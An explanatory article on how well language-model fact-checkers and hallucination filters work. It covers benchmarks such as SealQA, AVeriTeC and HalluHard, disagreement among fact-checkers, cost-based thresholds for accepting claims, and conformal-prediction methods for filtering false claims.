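| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, with search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
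| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| o3, high effort | Not tested | 14.4% | Not tested | 32.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |

Search nearly tripled GPT-5's score on Seal-0 but halved DeepSeek-R1's on Seal-Hard. The OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's own search tool, while DeepSeek-R1 received Google results in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1's score fell most on questions whose answers never change, which it had often answered correctly without search but got wrong when given the search results.

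More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on Seal-0, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning over noisy results may amplify irrelevant information. There is too little data to establish that, since o3's scores correspond to 13, 19 and 16 correct answers.

People found the questions hard too. Five researchers averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, with up to 15 minutes per question and unlimited use of Google. The best of them scored 64%, and o3 scored 28% on the same questions. When the researchers received five pages, one with the right answer and four with wrong or conflicting ones, their average rose only to 50.4%.

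All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Search companies now compete on the test. *Tavily Ranks #1 on SealQA and SimpleQA* (Hadar) reports that Tavily's rebuilt search service scored 49.5% on Seal-0 but 55.7% on Seal-Hard, which is below GPT-5's score. The questions are deliberately unusual, so none of these percentages estimates how often search misleads a model on an ordinary question.

### News questions

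Suzgun and colleagues used more typical questions. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they had a model write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six chatbots answered them with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly, and the average was 88.1%. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

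Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The chatbot found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| It found a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
| It gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| It overrode the evidence with its own beliefs or reasoning | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
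| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

The first two rows make up 71.5%, which is why Suzgun and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. Some of the errors in the second row are really disagreements between sources. The BBC article was the answer key, so a chatbot that answered "10–12%" to the question about Indian mariners was marked wrong even though its source may have been right about what it measured. The sorting was also uncertain, since all three models chose the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors.

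Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages about the same topic, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A verifier that checked the same pages would have approved many of those answers.

Accuracy fell much further, to between 19% and 70%, when Suzgun and colleagues made one detail in the question false, such as a name or a date, and added "insufficient information" as an option. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A checking system that turns a user's claim into a search query can carry the same kind of error into the search.

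### Political claims and curated evidence

If retrieval is the bottleneck, better evidence should help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model assessed more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. It either rated the claim on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answered that it had too little information. The score was macro F1 over the six ratings.

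Without search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. The reasoning models that beat their standard versions did so by 0.06 on average, and one reasoning model did worse than its standard version. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's two search models scored lower with search than without it. Those two models almost never cited a page, which suggests that they made little use of search.

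DeVerna and colleagues built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles for the curated condition and gave each model the three, six or nine that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its verdict. This is useful for falsehoods that politicians repeat and fact-checkers have already covered, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would judge claims that nobody has checked.

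The web-search result has a similar weakness, because in 46% of its responses GPT-4o's search version linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the answer.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the evidence systems had retrieved with evidence selected by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On social-media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate when given retrieved evidence than when shown the claim alone.

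These results seem to conflict with the Labor Day case, where the system had the evidence and misused it. The difficulty of the search explains much of the difference. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with about twenty million Wikipedia passages and large web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and repeated searches by the model didn't recover the loss. Even after a successful search, a model can fail to use what it reads. On SealQA, GPT-4.1 answered only 48% of questions correctly when given only the page containing the answer. A developer should therefore test a system once with its own search results and once with known good evidence before paying for a better search engine.

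### The AVeriTeC contests

AVeriTeC, short for Automated Verification of Textual Claims, is the main public contest that tests search and judgement together. Its claims come from real fact-checking articles, and teams may use only evidence published before the claim. They choose between "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A right verdict earns a point only if the team's evidence sufficiently matches what the annotators found:

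score = claims with a right verdict and adequate evidence / all claims

A system that guesses "refuted" without evidence therefore earns nothing, although 72% of the claims in the 2025 test were refuted.

| Contest | Task | Test of the evidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | Text claims, any model | Word overlap with the annotators' evidence | 63% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | Text claims, open-weight models, one minute per claim | A language model finds more than half of the annotators' facts in it | 33.2% |
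| AVerImaTeC 2026 | Claims with images, any model | The same kind of check, with a threshold of 30% | 54.5% |

The 2024 figure comes from *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) and the 2026 figure from *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The rules changed each time, so the scores don't show that fact-checking got worse and then better. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists the 2025 systems' scores under both the old and new scoring methods. The winner scored 0.41 under the old method and 0.33 under the new one, while the system with the highest old score, 0.46, scored 0.24 under the new one.

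Systems score higher when their evidence is ignored. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that two leading systems from 2024 chose the right verdict for 72% and 75% of the claims in a development set. But a strict evidence test can also reject valid evidence. For example, to compare alcohol consumption between countries, one checker might cite South Africa's rank in Africa and another its litres per person. Both are valid, but they share few words or facts. In 2026 the automatic evidence scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings, at about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two people.

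The systems do worst on claims where evidence is missing or mixed. In 2025 none scored above 0.1 on either class. In 2026 the winning system earned no points on about 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence", while the organisers' simple baseline, which ranked last overall, earned four. These classes made up only 8% of the test, so a team lost little by neglecting them, but a chatbot that must admit uncertainty needs to handle such claims.

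### How far fact-checkers agree

All these scores treat fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth, but fact-checkers sometimes disagree. Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two often agreed on statements that were plainly true or false, but much less often on those in the "half true" or "mostly false" range. They also rarely chose the same statements, with an overlap of about one in ten.

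Sian Lee and colleagues found closer agreement in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). Among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had rated, only one pair of verdicts conflicted after they allowed for small differences between the rating scales. A six-point test such as DeVerna and colleagues' makes no such allowance, so it counts "mostly true" as wrong when PolitiFact chose "half true", even though another professional fact-checker might also have chosen "mostly true". A score of 0.90 on that scale is therefore best read as success at reproducing PolitiFact's ratings.

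In AVeriTeC, one annotator collects evidence and gives a verdict, and a second gives a verdict from that evidence alone. If they differ, two more annotators try, and if those also differ, the organisers discard the claim. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but the test then contains fewer of the disputes that a deployed checker will meet. To qualify, annotators had to get more than half of the verdicts right in a practice round. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels depend on the evidence annotators found and reflect the biases of annotators and journalists.

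### Weighing sources

Models are poor at choosing between sources on their own. Research reviewed by Pham and colleagues found that models favour pages that look relevant to the question over pages with signs of credibility, such as scientific references. Developers can correct for this with reliability ratings, such as the scores from 0 to 100 that NewsGuard's journalists give news sites. But each rating covers a whole site, so it can't identify one bad article on a good site. A small local outlet may also have no rating, even when it is the only one that sent a reporter.

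A second approach is to prefer primary sources, such as the council's records for the bridge's opening date. Suppose ten websites give 1932 and the council's archive gives 1934. If all ten websites copied the same guidebook, they count as one source, and the archive is closer to the event. However, the people who produce primary sources have their own interests. The council's press release is good evidence of when the bridge opened but poor evidence that the project was well managed.

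If a conflict remains, the checker can report it: "The BBC's Hindi service gives 7%, while maritime sources give 10–12% for a different scope and period." Readers learn more from this than from either number alone. But it can mislead them if the checker gives a fringe website the same standing as a national statistics office, so the checker still has to judge which sources are credible.

Critics object that any such judgement reflects the politics of whoever makes it. Data from DeVerna and colleagues partly support this objection. The sources that OpenAI's search models cited had high NewsGuard ratings but leaned left. This remained true without PolitiFact, the most cited site, and with a different set of quality ratings. A conservative reader could reasonably ask whether the raters and the models have the same biases.

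One reply is that "left-leaning" here describes a site's audience. The measure is based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared the site's links on Twitter, so an accurate site would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared it. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the pattern comes from the models, the search tools or a real correlation between accuracy and political leaning. Comparing two sets of ratings can't settle this, because both sets of raters might have the same bias. A better test would take equal numbers of claims from each party's politicians, all checkable against public records, and compare how often highly rated and poorly rated sites get them wrong.

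A checker that refuses to weigh sources still isn't neutral, because search engines and contracts already affect which sources it uses. In the news study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies that copy its pages. Those restrictions have nothing to do with accuracy. If a developer publishes the ratings and rules a checker uses, critics can at least change them, run the same claims again and see which verdicts differ.

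## Setting the threshold for accepting a claim

A verifier usually returns a score, so a developer has to choose what happens to a claim at each score. The system can show the claim, show it with a warning, remove it or search for more evidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that uses the same threshold at several stages. The system first drafts an answer from memory and scores its own claims. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sites, writes a new answer and scores it against what it found. If that score is too low, it tries the open web, and if that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*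 (Joseph, 2025) describes a system for engineers that scores each claim separately. A low score triggers another search, and the system flags any claim it still can't verify.

Haque and colleagues give 70 out of 100 as an example threshold. Whether 70 is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is right, *A* the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of rejecting a true one. The expected costs are

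accepting: (1 − *p*) × *A*

rejecting: *p* × *R*

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*. Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *R*), so the system should accept the claim when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a missing one, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule follows the same logic, since abstaining scores better on average than answering when confidence is below a stated level. If the scores are real probabilities, MiniCheck's threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of 70% implies that a false acceptance is about 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection.

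Another search is most useful when a claim's probability of being right is near the threshold. Suppose *A* is 9 and *R* is 1, which puts the threshold at 90%. Accepting a claim that is 99% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.09, and rejecting one that is 20% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.2. For a claim at exactly 90%, either choice has an expected loss of 0.9. If a search adds a loss of 0.3 and always shows whether a claim is right, it is worth doing only for the claim at 90%.

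A warning costs less than removal when the claim is true, but it prevents harm only if readers take notice of it.

### When false claims are rare

Suppose an assistant's answers contain 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
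| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are right. The checker is still useful, because only 0.6% of the claims it accepts are false, compared with 5% of all claims. But deleting every flagged claim would remove 95 true claims along with the 45 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as much harm as a missing true one.

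If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would flag 450 false claims and 50 true ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. A developer who tests a checker on equal numbers of true and false claims will therefore expect far fewer false alarms than users of a mostly accurate assistant will see.

### Why an entailment score is not a probability of truth

The cost rule uses the probability that a claim is true, which an entailment score of 0.9 doesn't provide. The score estimates whether a passage supports the claim, but the passage may be wrong, as the driving-school page about Cwmbran's roundabouts was. A low score may mean only that the search found the wrong page.

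A verifier's score may not be the probability that the passage supports the claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues' score, for example, can be negative. Verifiers also learn their scores from training examples, and half of HalluGuard's training claims were supported, while few real assistants will produce the same share of supported claims. If a system compares a claim with 31 pieces of a document and keeps the highest score, one chance match can give an unsupported claim a high score.

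Calibration can turn such a score into a probability. A developer can collect several hundred claims from real use, have people label them as true or false, and group them by score. If 78% of the claims that score between 0.85 and 0.95 are true, the system should treat a score of 0.9 as a 78% chance that the claim is true. At a threshold of 90%, it would then reject a claim that scores 0.9, which it would have accepted on the raw score.

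### Conformal factuality, step by step

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) set the threshold using *conformal prediction*, a branch of statistics that uses labelled examples to put a guaranteed limit on a model's error rate. Their method works with any score, without turning it into a probability, though a poor score makes the method remove more true claims.

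1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims, score the claims and have people label them.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. This *candidate threshold* is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims goes to the bottom of the list.
4. Sort the *n* candidate thresholds from lowest to highest.
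5. Choose an error level α, the share of answers that may still contain a false claim after filtering. The threshold is the candidate in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If *k* is larger than *n*, remove everything.
6. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers have candidate thresholds of 0.20, 0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.91. A new answer about the Harwick Bridge contains four claims:

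- The bridge opened in 1932 (0.97).
- Anna Holt was its engineer (0.81).
- Holt published an article in The Structural Review in 1934 (0.55).
- The article described the bridge's design (0.40).

| Error level | Position | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 × 0.80 = 8 | 0.78 | Opening date, engineer |
| 10% | 10 × 0.90 = 9 | 0.91 | Opening date |
| 5% | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10 | None | None |

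The new answer also has a candidate threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its candidate is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it lies below 0.78, and a filter set at 0.78 then removes all the false claims, which gives the 80% guarantee. Nine labelled answers are too few for a 95% guarantee, because the new answer's candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

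The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking harder questions or the developer changes the model.

### What the guarantee covers

The 80% refers to whole answers, so one filtered answer in five may still contain a false claim. It is also an average over many possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of correct answers averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits.

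In tests on GPT-4, the method scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further answers. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations, and kept his work for The Globe and Mail. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

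A claim counts as correct here if it is labelled correct. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled subjective claims as correct, so an opinion can pass the filter without counting as an error. Labels can also be unreliable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a March 2026 study by Yi Chen and colleagues, used GPT-5 nano to label claims. Two graduate students who labelled 200 of them agreed with each other on 73% and with the model on about 77%. A 95% guarantee based on such labels means only that GPT-5 nano would label no claim incorrect in 95% of the answers.

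### Correct because empty

Under the guarantee, an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters. They let GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, search Wikipedia up to three times before answering each of 60 questions per dataset. In each of 100 random splits, they used half the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

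| Target | Natural Questions: answers with a claim left | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: answers with a claim left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

On Natural Questions at the 95% target, about 98% of the filtered answers counted as correct, including the 83% that were blank. Of the non-blank answers, 11% contained an unsupported claim. A user who reads "95% guaranteed" will probably expect that figure to be at most 5%.

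Two features of the experiment make the trade-off worse. With 30 calibration questions, the 95% threshold is the highest candidate, so a single false claim with a high score can leave most answers with no claims. The score was also crude because it multiplied the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim, and a false claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it. GPT-6 Luna also judged its own claims, so the support figures may be too high.

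Chen and colleagues found that strict targets left little true content, whichever score they tried. They recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are correct. They also check whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. If someone asks when the Harwick Bridge opened and the filter leaves only the name of its engineer, the answer is correct but doesn't tell them what they asked.

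### Better scores keep more claims

A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the filter would remove only false claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe real scores as only weakly correlated with the truth. Combining several scores lets the filter keep more claims. On medical questions, with a 90% guarantee, the filter kept 39% of claims on average using a learned combination of four scores, and 24% using a single score based on repeated answers.

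Larger models don't necessarily give better scores. Chen and colleagues compared entailment models with language models used as scorers, on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. They supplied a reference text for every question so failed searches couldn't distort the results. On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one from the same family with 32 billion. On mathematics, though, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

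Chen and colleagues estimate that, for the same amount of text, the small entailment model needed about 1/29 of the computation of gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 of that of Qwen3-8B, the two language models they tested as scorers in this comparison. They also say that the entailment models needed less than a hundredth of the computation, which is a larger saving than these estimates show. They often averaged five responses from the language model for each claim, which would increase the saving. Either saving is large for a company that checks millions of claims.

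Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, changed how the filter uses the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto's threshold depends on one false claim in each calibration answer, so one badly scored claim can have a large effect. Noh and colleagues ask three language models how likely each claim is to be true and take a weighted average. They rank an answer's claims from most to least likely and multiply the probabilities until the product falls below a threshold set on labelled answers. For the Harwick claims, the products are

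0.97

0.97 × 0.81 ≈ 0.79

0.97 × 0.81 × 0.55 ≈ 0.43

0.97 × 0.81 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.17

If the probabilities were accurate and the claims were independent, each product would equal the chance that all the claims kept so far are true. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter would normally keep two claims.

| Share of claims kept at a 90% target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
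|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 13% | 17% | 15% |

Noh and colleagues ran all three methods themselves. On the experts' questions, Cherian and colleagues' method kept slightly more claims but missed the target, with 85% of answers correct. Results also vary greatly between studies. At an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept about half the claims in their own test on biographies but 2% in Noh and colleagues' test. A developer can't assume that a published figure will hold for a different model, score and set of questions.

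### Different thresholds for different questions

A guarantee can hold on average even when answers to some groups of questions are much less reliable. Noh and colleagues applied a single threshold with an 80% target to medical answers. After filtering, 84% of the answers with a low risk of false claims were correct, compared with 73% of those with a high risk. Cherian and colleagues found that biographies of obscure people were less reliable than the guarantee suggested.

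One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, as Noh and colleagues do. This brought all three risk groups to within one percentage point of the 80% target. But each group then needs enough labelled answers of its own. A 95% guarantee for each of ten subjects takes at least 190 labelled answers in total, and many more to keep one bad answer from deciding a whole subject's threshold.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict from a question's text how strict its threshold needs to be, then adjust the claims' scores accordingly, instead of using fixed groups. A single threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. With the adjustment, both came close to the target. This method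 also takes a lot of data, and the researchers generated 300 answers for each of eight topics.

Cherian and colleagues also propose varying the guarantee from answer to answer. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no false claims required removing nearly the whole answer. Their method instead kept nearly all of it and reported a 63% chance that it contained no false claims. The method is designed to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

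Noh and colleagues object that a varying guarantee is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. When they tested one on biographies, letting it vary enough to keep about as many claims as their own method, only 72% of the answers were correct, compared with 90% for their method. A patient is still better off knowing that an answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors than reading it with no warning. But a buyer whose contract sets a minimum of 90% couldn't accept that answer, even if the 63% figure is accurate.

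All these filters delete claims, so the remaining text may have gaps in its argument or refer to something that was removed. A developer can use a language model to smooth the text, but this may add new errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating how the model generates the whole answer, so that nothing has to be cut afterwards.

### When use no longer matches the calibration data

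Chen and colleagues tested whether thresholds calibrated on one model's answers work on another's. They set thresholds on the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop was largest on mathematics. Some entailment scores still seemed to meet the target, but they kept very few claims and did worse when the researchers switched to a Llama model.

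In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of correct answers fell sharply as more claims were replaced. At 25%, adding enough of these false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target, but many more answers were empty. A developer wouldn't normally know how many to add, and adding too few left the share below the target.

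Harder questions have a similar effect. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter mostly on easy medical questions and tested it mostly on difficult ones. With an 80% target, 65% to 77% of answers were correct, depending on the risk group. They then resampled the calibration questions to resemble the new ones more closely, which raised the range to 75% to 84%. For this, the developer needs a sample of the new questions but no labels for them.

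Even changing a model's settings can break a guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, changing only the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are, and the *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The method returned a set of options meant to include the right answer 90% of the time, and it did so 90.2% of the time when the calibration and deployment settings matched. In one deployment setting, using thresholds calibrated under other settings reduced this to 64% on average and 51% at worst. The drop may be a different size for claim filtering, which the study didn't test, and it varied widely between models and datasets.

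Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating a threshold for every setting a company might use and applying the most cautious one. This covers known settings, but not a new model or new kinds of question. A company can detect problems from those by labelling a fresh sample of filtered answers after each change. If a 95% guarantee still holds, about 5 of 100 answers should contain a false claim. In that case, 12 or more would appear less than 1% of the time, so a company that finds that many should recalibrate before repeating the 95% figure to customers.

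## Experiments with search and checking

Researchers can test whether sources reduce hallucination by giving a model the same questions with and without web search. If the error rate is lower with search, the model may have replaced false claims with true ones, or it may have claimed less. The result also depends on which checker marks the answers, because a system built around one checker tends to do well when a similar one marks it.

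### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard, the test of long conversations that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that a mechanic on trial for assault had said, the night before the alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

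To limit costs, Fan and colleagues marked only a sample of claims in law, research and medicine. They used 100 conversations per subject and drew five claims at random from each answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. In programming, they marked each of the 600 answers as a whole. An answer failed if it contained even one invented package, import or function, such as "pandas.read_jsonl".

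| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (share of answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine, where both models had done worst without search.

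Two of the rates rose with search, GPT-5.2's on legal cases and Claude's in programming, but neither rise is convincing. Even if search had no effect and all claims or answers were independent, chance would produce gaps this large about one time in four or five. Claims from the same conversation tend to be similar, which makes chance an even more likely explanation. Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort without search moved its legal rate more than search did, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The legal result is better read as showing no measurable benefit from search than as showing harm.

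Taking the same number of claims from each answer makes long and short answers easier to compare. But a model could lower its rate by adding easy facts, since more of the randomly drawn claims would then be easy ones. The method also doesn't show whether search led the models to correct a detail or leave it out.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in first answers came back later, and hallucination rates in the three subjects with citations rose as the conversations went on. In programming they fell, probably because users moved from "build this" to narrower requests. Catching a false reference in the first answer, rather than at the end of the conversation, can therefore prevent several later errors.

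### Finding a source and reading it

For research questions, the HalluHard judge's separate verdicts on references and on content show what search did.

| Research questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content failures | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Unsupported, among claims with a sound reference | 74% | 24% | 66% | 49% |

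The last row follows from the overall rates. With search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 52.6% of its claims. Subtracting the 6.4% with a faulty reference leaves 46.2% of all claims citing a sound reference that didn't support them. Since 93.6% of claims had a sound reference, the share of those that were unsupported is 46.2/93.6, or about 49%.

Search therefore prevented most reference errors for both models, but GPT-5.2 still misreported real works about half the time. A model can get a title, an author and a year from a list of search results, but it has to read the work to report its findings. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. The judge could open them, so it caught details that the models had guessed.

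Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which may partly explain Claude's better result. An encyclopaedia article opens as an ordinary web page and usually states its facts plainly, so a model can more easily use it to support a claim. A scientist might still prefer the original paper, provided the model had read it. A contract that requires citations should also require a check of the cited text, because with search alone most references are real but their summaries are unreliable.

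### OpenAI's tests with browsing on and off

OpenAI made the same kind of comparison on easier questions in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. The prompts came from LongFact and the biography test FActScore. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the claims in each answer, looked them up in batches of ten with its own browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

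| Share of claims that were wrong | GPT-5 thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, people, places and other objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing made the largest difference to o3's biographies, where OpenAI measured an error rate of 24.2% without it and 5.7% with it. On broad concepts, which the training data cover well, browsing lowered o3's error rate by only 1.4 points and GPT-5's by 0.4. GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three sets, so on these questions switching to the better model reduced errors more than giving o3 a search tool did.

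The grader, o3, was one of the two models in the table, and it probably drew on many of the same web pages as the models it graded. If a website gives a wrong birth date, a model with browsing may repeat it, and o3 may then confirm it from the same website. That would make browsing look better than it is. OpenAI compared a similar grader with people in a separate test on everyday ChatGPT conversations, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, a grader that disagrees with people on a quarter of claims is an imprecise way to distinguish an error rate of 0.7% from one of 1.1%.

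Error rates were higher in the everyday conversations, all of which had browsing on. OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 averaged 7.7, so GPT-5 didn't get its lower error rate by saying much less.

### Why one test gives 1% and another 30%

The rates for GPT-5 (1%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30%), both with search, come from tests that measure different things, so they do not mean that Claude invents thirty times as much.

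LongFact and the biographies mostly concern subjects with plenty of web pages about them, while HalluHard's questions lead to details of little-known papers, particular guidelines and court opinions. The tests also treat a true claim with a bad citation differently. Suppose a model correctly states that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932 but links to a page without the date. OpenAI's grader would look for the date anywhere on the web and mark the claim true. The HalluHard judge would find that the cited page doesn't support the claim and count it as a hallucination. The 30% is therefore the rate of claims that their cited sources don't support, and some of those claims are true.

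Easy tests also stop being informative once models can search. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, and Fan and colleagues report 95.1% with it. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

Buyers can't assume that either figure is the error rate of their own product, because that rate depends on what users ask. A company whose staff ask about well-documented companies should expect a rate nearer the first figure, while one whose lawyers ask for the holding of an obscure case should plan for the second.

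### Newer models

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing on in each of five areas, including law, tax and current news. The same model failed on 35.6% of HalluHard's legal claims with search, although the marking rules differ, as described above.

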